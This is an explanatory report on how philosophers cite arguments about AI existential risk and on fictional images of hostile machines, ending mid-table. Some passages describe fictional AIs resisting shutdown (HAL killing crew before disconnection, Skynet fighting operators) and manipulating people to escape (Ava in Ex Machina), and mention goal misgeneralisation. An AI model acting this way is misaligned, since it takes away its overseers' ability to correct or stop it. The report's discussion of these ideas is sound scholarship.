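In May 2022 Charlie Steiner, who writes about how to give AI systems the goals people want, published *Reading the ethicists*. He had read a special issue on AI from the October 2020 volume of *Science and Engineering Ethics*, then skimmed the journal's later articles for interesting ones. Most of the more than 45 papers he looked at were about present-day technology, such as self-driving cars and hospital drones, or about whether robots should have rights. Few dealt mainly with AI that surpasses people. A fair number mentioned it, and their authors cited Bostrom but seldom each other.

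Totschnig wrote the first paper in the special issue to take superhuman AI seriously. It was a response to Bostrom and others, who hold that a self-improving machine would keep its goals because a machine that wants something has no reason to stop wanting it. Totschnig replied that a machine that improves its picture of the world must translate its old goals into new concepts, and that the goals themselves don't determine the right translation. For example, a machine told to protect every species might learn that biologists define species in several ways, and would have to choose one definition. Totschnig concluded that we need not fear a machine that turns everything into paper clips, but also can't hope to control a superhuman machine. Steiner accepted the point about translation but not the conclusion, because a goal can change without changing radically.

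Many of Totschnig's references were to people Steiner called "the usual suspects": Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy. Russell and Yampolskiy are computer scientists, so Totschnig was also answering people outside philosophy, though none of the four is known for building neural networks.

A month later, in *Reading the ethicists 2*, Steiner searched specifically for papers on aligning AGI with human values. He skimmed five years of titles, and sometimes abstracts, in seven journals. About ten papers per journal per year, roughly 350 in total, looked even remotely relevant. He kept 18 after a closer reading. *Minds and Machines* and *Ethics and Information Technology* had six each, and two of the seven journals had none. Steiner concluded that there was no field yet, because nearly all the authors he didn't already know were writing their first paper on the subject.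 He expected one to form in about 15 years.

Steiner's notes are informal, and he has a stake in the matter because he wants ethicists to work on alignment. He threw out papers he found dull and those that merely pointed out that the problem exists. He was also looking for authors he had never heard of, so the 18 papers may not represent what better-known people published. He describes *Science and Engineering Ethics* as a minor journal. He didn't count references, so his remark that everyone cites Bostrom is an impression, though a plausible one.

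### Frankenstein, the golem and King Midas

Steiner also looked in *AI Ethics*, a textbook by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, hoping to read about the ethics of superintelligence, and was disappointed. According to Steiner, the chapter on superintelligence goes over Frankenstein and the legend of the golem, a clay servant that its maker brings to life, and the next chapter revives old arguments by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that general AI is impossible.

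Starting a chapter with the stories can make sense, because students already know them and may have absorbed the idea that creations turn on their creators without examining it. But tracing a fear to an old story doesn't settle whether the fear is justified. A reader could finish the chapter knowing why people worry about intelligent machines and still not know Bostrom's argument.

Other ethicists use a story to explain one step of an argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) retell the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. They use it to show how a machine could do exactly what its makers asked and still ruin them. Readers can assess that step without relying on the myth.

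In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Frank and Klincewicz think that science fiction has sometimes been ahead of scholars. In the 1995 animated film *Ghost in the Shell*, a cyborg says she feels human only because of the way others treat her. Philosophers later developed a similar idea, that a robot's moral standing might depend on its relationships rather than on what goes on inside it. Frank and Klincewicz still advise ethicists not to make too much of such examples, which could distract from serious questions about future AI.

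### A count of references

Encyclopedia authors try to cover the main positions, so their entries are a convenient place to check whom scholars treat as worth answering. The table below, a small count made for this report, compares the section on superintelligence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, first published in 2020, with the same section in the revised entry, which has references up to 2026. Each work counts once, however often it comes up. The fields are those of the lead authors, since the text often shortens the other names to "et al."

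| | Older section | Revised section |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 57 | 63 |
| Lead authors | 38 | 49 |
| Philosophers | 12 | 22 |
| Computer scientists and roboticists | 13 | 12 |
| Of these, known mainly for deep learning | 2 | 1 |
| Others, such as physicists, mathematicians and novelists | 13 | 15 |
| Works that Bostrom wrote or edited, alone or with others | 9 | 6 |

About a third of the lead authors cited in the older section were computer scientists or roboticists, but only two were known mainly for deep learning, and neither was cited for an opinion about danger. The section cited David Silver and colleagues for the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez for their estimate that the computing power available to train an AI system was doubling every 3.4 months.

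The older section mentioned that practitioners often assume superintelligence isn't coming, and gave the roboticist Rodney Brooks as an example. It suggested that they might fear bad publicity, overestimate the practical problems, or have good grounds for their view. The first two are reasons to discount the view, and readers had to look up Brooks's article to learn his grounds for it.

In the revised section, the share of philosophers rose from 32% to 45%, while the share of computer scientists and roboticists fell from 34% to 24%. Bostrom's share also fell, but most of what he lost went to other philosophers. Vincent Müller, who wrote the original entry, has seven works cited and is now the only person with more than Bostrom.

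The revised section also obscures the warnings of two well-known builders, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. It names Amodei as an optimist, alongside the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in contrast to the pessimists Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It cites Bengio for "general considerations of risk", as distinct from existential risk. The section does say that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme in the major AI companies, but it refers readers to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy for the argument itself. It doesn't mention Hinton or LeCun.

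Steiner's forecast of 15 years now looks too slow. Of the 63 works in the revised section, 21 date from 2023 or later or were forthcoming, and most of their lead authors are philosophers. They disagree about particular premises, as people in an established field do. Müller and Michael Cannon, for instance, argue against combining Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with his claim of instrumental convergence, because the two rely on different notions of intelligence, only one of which includes moral thinking. Leonard Dung has defended the orthogonality thesis.

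One entry can't represent all ethics writing, and the classification of some people is debatable. Anders Sandberg, for example, trained in computational neuroscience but spent years at Bostrom's institute, and is counted here under "others". Reclassifying a few such people would change the totals for philosophy and computer science, but there would still be only one or two deep learning researchers.

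### Technical authors and philosophers on AGI

For an earlier study of 81 articles and books on the ethics of AGI, a social scientist compared technical authors with philosophers and scholars in neighbouring fields, such as theology and anthropology. In May 2019 the researcher searched two databases for texts that combined ethics with terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence". Of the 81 texts, 38 came from Engineering Village, an index of engineering research, 39 came from PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, and four came from both. The researcher read them all closely, marked passages about ethics, and grouped the passages into themes, counting a theme as present if an author argued for it in at least one paragraph.

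Both groups treated existential risk as the central problem. They also agreed that people alive now have duties to future generations, and that nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether a machine could suffer. The agreement on existential risk is less striking because the search terms favoured texts about superhuman machines. Someone writing about biased hiring software would have had no reason to use the word "superintelligence", so the search would have missed the article.

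The groups disagreed about who should govern AGI. Technical authors tended to want experts in charge, because they thought the public lacked the knowledge to judge and politicians thought only of the next election. Two of them proposed balancing democracy with limited "high-level benevolent stewardship". The philosophers and writers in related fields preferred public deliberation, and some doubted that there are any experts on AGI, since nobody can test a prediction about a machine that doesn't exist. They were also more pessimistic. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, 21% of a mostly theoretical group of respondents thought that AGI would turn out extremely badly, compared with 7% of a more technical group.

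Technical authors and philosophers also disagreed about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Technical authors were more hopeful that an AGI could discover moral facts. Some pointed out that most societies condemn murder and incest, and took this as a sign that moral beliefs converge. One of the sceptics replied that if there are no moral facts, a machine sent to find them might settle on an arbitrary rule and treat it as a moral fact. Technical authors were also more inclined than the philosophers to want fixed rules. The researcher had expected them to judge actions mainly by their consequences, as Bostrom had predicted programmers would.

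The study grouped texts by database, though, whatever the author's training, so the two groups are not really two professions. The technical side therefore includes a quotation from a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on keeping a superintelligence confined, and Yampolskiy appears on both sides. Ben Goertzel, one of the most quoted technical authors, is a veteran of AGI research who has long favoured other approaches besides deep learning. The study does not quote Hinton, Bengio or LeCun. The view it calls technical is mostly that of people who had chosen to write about AGI before 2019, which few leading deep learning researchers had done.

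### Where the sceptics publish

Many critics of existential risk have not set out their case in journals, so ethicists who want to answer them often have to cite other sources. Swoboda and colleagues found these critics' objections mostly in interviews, opinion articles, blogs and social media. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that a superintelligent system was very unlikely to be indifferent to human values. Timnit Gebru made her criticisms at a conference on digital rights. Swoboda and colleagues knew of hardly any scholarly work that developed the sceptical position carefully, apart from exceptions such as the paper by Müller and Cannon.

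They therefore reconstructed three common objections themselves. One is the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In their version, it does so through four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate discussions of policy, and ask to regulate themselves.
- Companies turn public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

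Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first effect is unproven. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the fear. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. They answer the claim of a second effect by pointing out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives. This reply is weaker, because a list of signatures doesn't show which signatories ministers listen to.

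Their claim about where sceptics publish is also an impression, since they describe no systematic search of the journals. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But the older encyclopedia section partly supports their claim, since two of the sceptics it cites are Brooks, who wrote on the web, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote in the online magazine *Aeon*.

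For many years, a scholar who relied on academic books and journals would have found Bostrom's argument worked out in detail but few of the replies to it. That would make Bostrom the natural person to discuss, even for someone who thought he was wrong. This gap seems to be closing. Swoboda and colleagues quote the philosopher David Thorstad from his blog, while the revised encyclopedia section cites his 2025 work on whether AI is heading for a singularity.

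### Why ethics and safety researchers seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, because a citation doesn't mean that two people have ever discussed anything. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from the safety list and how many from the ethics list, then scored each author by their papers.

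Roytburg and Miller used these scores to calculate homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They measured it as the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same community, either safety or ethics, and found 83.1%. If the two groups were equal in size and mixed at random, the share would be about 50%.

They describe these as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side, which can't be quite right, because a joint paper by a safety author and an ethics author would be on both their records. The pairs that cross the divide must therefore include people who have done some of each. These people make up 51% of the 4,564 in the network, so the result depends heavily on how one sorts them. A joint paper also makes its authors' scores more similar, which raises homophily even if people choose their co-authors without regard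 to community. The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% figure may overstate it.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the communities. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the community labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the divide between safety and ethics explains almost none of this concentration. Chains of five or fewer steps connected only 16.9% of the cross-community pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence of separation.

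The co-authorship figures can't show whom ethicists cite, because an ethicist might cite Bostrom in every paper and never write one with anybody who agrees with him. They also cover only twelve conferences, not the philosophy journals where many ethicists publish. They do suggest that an ethicist who criticises safety research seldom has a safety researcher as a co-author to object before the paper comes out.

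Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how the two communities can share a conference but hold separate panels, with each stating its priorities and avoiding the hard questions about how they conflict. One result is that researchers on one side rediscover ideas from the other without citing them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish this from hostility, in which people try to discredit the other side, and from a refusal to discuss the disagreement at all. They prefer a fourth approach, in which both sides identify their differences and work together on the problems they share. Because their data consist of titles and abstracts, they can't measure how often these citations are missing.

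### Who counts as an AI ethicist?

So far "ethicist" has covered both moral philosophers and the wider community of AI ethics researchers. Frank and Klincewicz would use the word more narrowly. They think the people best placed to do AI ethics have doctoral-level training in moral philosophy, publish in respected venues in that field, and belong to its professional community. They also think an AI ethicist should know a good deal about AI, which they admit is hard for a philosopher.

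Frank and Klincewicz want a strict standard because a loose one is easy to abuse. A company can give a public relations expert an ethics title and carry on as before. A government can pick whichever adviser already agrees with it, which is known as ethics shopping. They suspect that Britain did this in 2023, when the government closed its data ethics advisory board and said it preferred to choose from a pool of outside experts. They concede that they don't know the details of the decision.

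A doctorate in philosophy doesn't guarantee independence, however. Iason Gabriel, whose paper on values and alignment Steiner recommended, works at Google DeepMind. A government could also choose professors who share its views as easily as it could choose consultants who do.

Frank and Klincewicz recognise that their standard could exclude people who should be heard. More than 80% of those who earn philosophy doctorates in the United States are white, and the people most affected by predictive policing may have no academic training. Frank and Klincewicz want such people in the discussion, though not necessarily as ethicists.

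By this standard, Bostrom would have a good claim to be an ethicist, since he has a doctorate in philosophy and has published in ethics journals. Gebru is a computer scientist and would not qualify, even though she is one of the best-known names in AI ethics. Many of the researchers who measure bias in software and publish at AI ethics conferences would not qualify either.

Whom we should expect ethicists to cite also depends on how we define them. If they are moral philosophers, we should expect them to cite other philosophers. If they include everyone in AI ethics research, they engage with AI developers all the time, but mostly by discussing their products. When Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues wrote about the dangers of large language models, they were criticising systems built by Google and other companies, and didn't need to discuss whether the engineers feared extinction.

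### Should philosophers answer the builders instead?

In the encyclopedia sections, philosophers generally argue with Bostrom rather than with the people who train today's leading AI systems, and some people complain about this. But philosophers don't ignore everyone with technical knowledge, since Russell and Yampolskiy are among the authors they cite most readily.

Timing explains part of the pattern. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in 2015 Bengio was still complaining about fear-mongering. A philosopher looking for a detailed argument to examine in 2020 had few AI developers to choose from. Timing doesn't excuse the pattern in the revised entry, which came out after Hinton and Bengio had been warning the public for years.

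The form of their warnings matters too, because a philosopher needs premises that can be true or false, and Bostrom supplied them. Hinton has made much of his case in interviews, where he may give a probability without explaining each step behind it. Swoboda and colleagues mention Hinton at the start of their paper to show that eminent people are worried, but they rely on Bostrom, Russell and others to set out the argument for existential risk. However, they reconstructed the sceptics' arguments from newspapers and blogs, and someone could do the same with interviews of Hinton or LeCun.

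Philosophers can also address the disagreement among AI's builders without naming them. LeCun differs from Hinton and Bengio largely over instrumental convergence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to recent philosophical work on that claim. A good objection to instrumental convergence would help LeCun's case even if it didn't cite him.

Some of the questions don't call for an engineer, such as whether a tiny chance of an enormous loss should outweigh a moderate but certain one. Philosophers call the view that it should "fanaticism", and several of the newer works in the revised section are about it. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend money on a remote risk of extinction or on people whom a biased system is harming now.

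The complaint is more convincing where the argument depends on how AI systems behave. Totschnig asked whether a machine would keep its goals as it learned more, and answered by thinking about what goals are. But a trained network may learn a different goal from the one its makers intended, like the agent that ignored the coin. People who train such systems can say how often this happens and whether more training fixes it. A philosopher who works only from Bostrom's 2014 book will miss that evidence, because most of it is newer than the book.

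## Where do the images of hostile machines come from?

Many images people associate with dangerous AI are older than computers. Storytellers described artificial servants that escape their masters centuries before anyone could build one. Film-makers later added the spaceship computer that refuses orders, the metal skeleton with a gun and the military network that becomes self-aware. Newspapers and picture agencies now use these images to illustrate almost every kind of AI, including software that has nothing to do with robots.

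### Servants that turn on their makers

The earliest intelligent machines in Western literature were loyal. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, begins with Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden attendants that think, speak and serve him faithfully. In Greek legend, Hephaestus also made Talos, a bronze giant that threw stones at pirates and invaders off Crete but did not threaten the islanders.

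Suspicion came later. Until the late thirteenth century, mechanical skills survived mostly in the Byzantine and Islamic worlds, and western Europeans associated them with foreigners. People then told stories about scholars such as Roger Bacon, who supposedly made a bronze head that could answer any question. The stories ended badly, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying the head, and the moral was that mortals should not have such power.

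In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) compare the golem, the clay servant of Jewish folklore, to a computer program that acts on a person's behalf, and note that golems often escape human control. A golem can cause trouble without being angry. In one tale from Prague, a woman tells a golem to fetch water, and it floods the house because nobody has told it to stop.

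Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the artificial being a motive for turning on its maker. Victor Frankenstein makes a creature out of dead bodies and abandons it, and it takes revenge by killing his family and friends. Shelley gives him much of the blame. The creature is flesh and blood, but the book became the model for later stories about artificial beings that rise up against people.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) replaced the single monster with a workforce. A factory sells artificial workers, who revolt and kill everyone except one man. Čapek called them robots, after a Czech word for forced labour. They are biological too, though the word soon came to mean a machine. In *Life, but not as we know it* (2018), Goode argues that mainstream science fiction has encouraged people to think of technology as either serving us or enslaving us. An unfair hiring program is hard to fit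 into that scheme, since it neither disobeys its owner nor rules anyone.

Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) made the robot's metal body famous. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* recounts how the inventor Rotwang builds a robot that looks exactly like Maria, a saintly revolutionary, to sow chaos. The robot does what its maker wants, so the film is as much about misuse as about rebellion.

Isaac Asimov, who began writing about robots around 1940, was tired of the rebellion plot and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". He gave his own robots three laws: they must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the others. But most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone, so the problem shifts from rebellion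 to instructions that turn out to mean something unexpected.

Some institutions have nevertheless treated the laws as a starting point for real rules. Osawa and colleagues mention robot charters at Chiba University in Japan and in South Korea. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about technology, calls the laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

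### Networks that wake up

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship and is portrayed mainly through a red lens and a calm voice. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL kills all but one of the crew because it considers the mission too important for people to put at risk. Few famous fictional machines match the argument from instrumental convergence more closely.

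Some writers imagined machines spread across a whole society. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people worship a global machine and depend on it for everything until it breaks down. The danger comes from their dependence on the machine, which is not hostile to them. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer becomes conscious after engineers repeatedly add hardware to it, and it helps the Moon's colonists rebel against their rulers on Earth.

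In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer network that runs American defences, becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It also sends out the Terminator, a killing machine with a metal skeleton under human skin. Skynet is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about, but a network is hard to photograph, and newspapers mostly used images of the skeleton.

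In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already defeated humanity. They keep people unconscious and feed them a simulated world that most believe is real. The film added mass deception to the image of hostile machines, and its columns of falling green symbols became a standard way to illustrate AI.

More recent films often make the machine a companion or a manipulator. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot called Ava escapes from her maker's house by persuading a visitor that she cares about him. The doll in *M3GAN* (2022) has orders to protect a girl from harm and kills people who threaten or upset her. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) features the Entity, a program that falsifies digital information and uses people for physical work. The doll has a badly chosen goal and the Entity acts through people, so both are closer to safety researchers' examples than Frankenstein's creature is.

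Fictional machines usually look human, and the Royal Society gives several reasons. People in the West tend to think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture any other intelligence in human form, as they did with angels and demons. Many fictional machines also do human jobs, like the translator C-3PO in *Star Wars*, and films need actors to play them.

Fiction also favors disasters for practical reasons. Stories need conflict, and a world in which AI has solved every problem is dull to read about. Studios like to finance films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why they kept making Terminator films for decades. These reasons don't depend on how likely a real machine is to turn on people, so the number of hostile machines on screen doesn't show how great the danger is.

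Writers may not have been trying to predict anything either. The scholar Anna McFarlane, quoted in Reviews in History, thinks that cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction about people entangled with computer networks, "diagnoses the state of technology in the present". The Royal Society suggests that the fear of domination by a cleverer machine might reflect colonial history, in which one group justified ruling another by claiming to be more intelligent. That may explain some of the fear's appeal, though it would be hard to test.

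### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four matching pairs. The last column of the table below gives an example story for each pair.

| Hope | Matching fear | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive and healthy | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human | *Transcendence* (2014): a scientist's mind survives in a computer and becomes a dictator |
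| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947): robots take over so many tasks that people have nothing left to do |
| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its owners | *The Terminator*: a defence network attacks the people it was meant to defend |

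Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain in *Scary Robots* (2019) how the hopes build on one another. People want to stay alive, then to be free of drudgery, then to enjoy their free time, and they want power to protect all this. Each fear comes from pursuing the corresponding hope too far. For instance, someone who replaces enough of her body to live forever may no longer be the same person.

In Cave and Dihal's scheme, control makes the difference between hope and fear. For example, an army with intelligent weapons feels safe as long as the weapons obey. The Royal Society describes a separate analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI.

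The categories are hard to keep apart, though. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned each one into a sentence for a survey, their sentence for obsolescence mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising, which they had meant to put under alienation.

Disinformation and discrimination by software don't obviously fit any of the four fears. Bostrom's calculating machine is also an awkward example of an uprising, because it isn't hostile to its owners and is still doing the task they gave it. Someone who knew AI only from these stories would be ready to worry about rebellion and unemployment, but might not think of a biased hiring program or a badly specified goal.

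Osawa and colleagues classified the machines instead of the feelings about them. Seven specialists from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan helped them to study 115 fictional AI systems. They recorded nine characteristics of each system and used statistical methods to group similar ones. This produced four types:

- humanlike characters
- intelligent machines
- helpers, such as vehicles and equipment
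- infrastructure

The researchers chose the systems partly for their diversity, so the results can't show how common each type is in science fiction. They do show that writers have imagined much more than humanoid robots. That makes it harder to blame fiction alone for the narrow range of pictures in the news.

### The man who builds the machine

Films also rarely portray the makers of AI as women. For *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues compiled a list of 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. AI featured in 142 of them, and 86 of these showed or referred to at least one AI scientist or engineer. Of the 116 AI scientists and engineers in these films, nine (8%) were female.

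The 116 include companies, aliens and robots. One of the nine women is an emoji who runs a corporation in *The Emoji Movie*, and another is an alien in a *Transformers* film. Counting only humans leaves seven women and 88 men, which hardly changes the share of women, at 7%. The earliest of the women is Frau Farbissina, in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*.

Cave and colleagues point out that men are even more dominant on screen (92%) than among real AI professionals (78%). The comparison is a little unfair because the 78% figure is recent and some of the films are much older. Women were rarer still among directors, with only two of the 142 films directed by a woman, in both cases alongside a man.

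The few women on screen often have lesser roles. Cave and colleagues write that four of them are inferior or subservient to a man, but they name five: three employees, a wife and a daughter. The wife, Evelyn Caster in *Transcendence*, has a doctorate and understands her husband's AI system well enough to take it apart and rebuild it, but at a public lecture she only introduces him.

Cave and colleagues coded 38 of the makers as geniuses, and 37 were male. Tony Stark in *Iron Man* designs a circuit board at the age of four. Nathan in *Ex Machina* works alone in a house reachable only by helicopter. Other inventors build a humanlike machine to replace someone they have lost or to serve as an ideal lover. The researchers fear that such characters put women off careers in AI, which is plausible, but a count of characters can't show it.

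The lone genius also gives a misleading idea of how AI might go wrong. In many films the trouble starts with one man's grief or vanity, whereas large teams build today's leading systems and a failure may not be any one person's doing. The 32 films in which a corporation made the AI are closer to reality, and in ten of those no individual scientist was in charge. The count stops in 2020, so it leaves out *M3GAN*, whose inventor is a woman.

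### Terminators, brains and white robots

AI is hard to illustrate because most of it is software, which doesn't look like anything. According to the Royal Society, many British newspapers and websites illustrate articles about AI safety with pictures of the Terminator. Editors in a hurry use familiar pictures, and outlets that depend on advertising have a reason to prefer sensational ones. This account comes from experts at workshops, though, and they did not count pictures.

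Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also mentioned the Terminator most often when they discussed what shapes public perception, followed by HAL. They were judging the influence on other people, which is easy to exaggerate. A 2019 German survey, cited in the thesis chapter *AI and science fiction*, is better evidence of the Terminator's fame. When asked which intelligent machines they knew from films, books or comics, 76% of people aged 16 and over named the Terminator, though knowing the character doesn't mean they believe anything like it will exist.

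*Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports that 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" on the stock picture website Shutterstock contained humanoids or robots. In one set of 20 pictures from an image generator, 19 contained humanoids. Twenty pictures are too few for a firm comparison, and the results depend on the wording of the request. But image generators learn from existing pictures, so they could well reinforce the habit of depicting AI as a humanoid or robot.

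The project Better Images of AI has campaigned since 2021 for different pictures and offers a free library of them. Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, wrote its guide after a year of roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, research and the arts. They advise against eight common elements, including descending code, men in suits and anything from science fiction. They have a separate objection to each:

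- White robots associate intelligence with white people.
- Glowing brains suggest that a machine can do whatever a human brain can, or soon will.
- A robot hand reaching for a human one, after Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, makes AI look godlike and flatters its developers.
- Blue can seem male, clinical and distant, and may encourage people to accept the technology with resignation.

Their most important objection is that a humanoid robot seems to act of its own free will, so readers forget the people who made the system and should answer for it. If an article about a faulty welfare program carries a picture of an android, readers may not think of the officials who bought the program. Maggie Mustaklem, an Oxford researcher, makes a related complaint in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*. She asks why robots illustrate stories about technology that has nothing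 to do with them.

Dihal and Duarte recommend pictures that show what a system can really do, include the people who build and use it, and match the particular technology. They also suggest leaving AI out of the image when the story is about something else. An article about AI in agriculture, for instance, might need a picture of a farm more than one of a computer. Habit makes such alternatives hard to think of. A researcher from Nigeria told one roundtable about trying to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI and thinking only of "brains and neurons and blue".

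The guide is based on the opinions of people who work with these pictures, not on tests of how readers respond to them. Dihal and Duarte's description of AI technologies as highly specialised is also dated, since one chatbot can now write a poem, a legal letter and a computer program.

Their rule about showing only what AI can do works well for a story about medical scans. It helps less with a story about superintelligence, which doesn't exist and so can't be shown honestly by that standard. An editor could use a photograph of the people who disagree about it, but then the choice of people, rather than a robot, would frame the story.

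### Is Japan different?

People who think that hostile machines are a Western obsession usually point to Japan. The Royal Society contrasts the Terminator, the most common image of intelligent machines in Britain, with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who is the usual choice in Japan. It also mentions Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a giant robot that does nothing without its remote control. On this view, Japanese writers portray robots as friends or tools more often than as slaves or servants, so the robots have less reason to rebel.

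The contrast is weaker than these examples make it look. A single mascot for each country leaves out most of what people there read and watch. Western audiences are fond of R2-D2 and WALL-E, and Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about a society run by benevolent machines.

Japanese writers have imagined threatening machines too. In *Voice Net* (1970) by Shinichi Hoshi, computers on the telephone network collect people's secrets and quietly take control. In *Ghost in the Shell*, a program becomes conscious in the network and hacks into people's minds. Even Astro Boy's story begins like *Frankenstein*. His inventor builds him to replace a dead son, is disappointed with the result and sells him to a circus.

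Friendly images of machines can also mislead. Osawa and colleagues mention the scholar Jennifer Robertson, who criticised the Japanese government's vision of a future with robots because it tended to confirm sexist ideas from classic science fiction. The image of a cheerful household robot might reassure people about machines while preserving old assumptions about who does the housework.

"Western" is also a loose label for the hostile tradition. The golem comes from Jewish folklore, the robot from a Czech play and Maria's metal double from a German film. English-speaking writers and film-makers took up these figures and spread them around the world. The Royal Society concentrated on portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West, and in 2018 it listed comparisons with other regions among the subjects for further research.

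### Scientists who help with the stories

Scientists often complain about science fiction, but some have helped make it. Kubrick consulted I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, for *2001*. Good had published his argument about an intelligence explosion three years before the film came out. In the novel, which Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, Minsky and Good show in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, and engineers use the method to make HAL's brain. HAL was therefore partly based on what AI researchers of the 1960s thought possible.

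Writers have also advised scientists. The novelists Satoshi Hase and Taiyo Fujii joined the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and Hase is also one of the researchers who classified the 115 fictional systems with Osawa. Microsoft commissioned several writers to produce short stories based on its laboratories' work. A company that pays for stories about its own research has an interest in how they turn out, though fiction can also help engineers imagine how people would react to an invention.

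Many researchers credit fiction for their interest in the field or for particular ideas. *What AI researchers read* reports interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. Literature played a part in six areas:

- what they studied
- their choice of career
- the communities they formed
- how they explained their work
- how they thought about ethics
- how they imagined future societies

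In a blog post about the study, Sarah Dillon (2022) describes the relationship between science and literature as a two-way street. The study's twenty interviews are enough to show that such influences exist, but not how common they are.

The anthropologist Beth Singler told the University of Cambridge that most AI stories are "written for and by young, white men", and that this directly influences researchers and their work. If so, the narrow range of scientists in films may affect which machines people try to build, as well as who wants to build them.

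Osawa and colleagues give more specific examples from Japan. Jun Rekimoto named JackIn, a system that lets someone share another person's view from a distance, after a phrase in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Masahiko Inami's work on making objects look transparent drew on the optical camouflage in *Ghost in the Shell*. In cases like Inami's, the inventor had seen the fiction and set out to build something similar, although people like to say that science fiction predicted the invention.

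## How is science fiction used in arguments about AI risk?

Science fiction appears on every side of the argument about AI risk. Journalists use it to illustrate warnings, sceptics use it to ridicule them, and campaigners have had to decide whether to embrace or disown it. Some of the people who complain most about science-fiction films have also written stories themselves.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

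In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, director of futures at the Future of Life Institute, says that when the institute began to warn people about AI, every news story on its work included a Terminator. She objects that people then imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real AI systems have no malevolence.

Others who worry about AI have distanced themselves from the film too. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people picture robots that hate humanity, so they find the subject ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible on his side expected computers to start hating people for no reason.

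The pseudonymous writer skluug, who collected these remarks in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks they misdescribe the film. In *The Terminator*, a character explains that Skynet, the defence network, "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In *Terminator 2*, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. Neither explanation mentions hatred. The complaint fits *The Matrix* better, because a machine in that film makes an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

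| | The first two *Terminator* films | The argument for existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat | The machine need not hate anyone |
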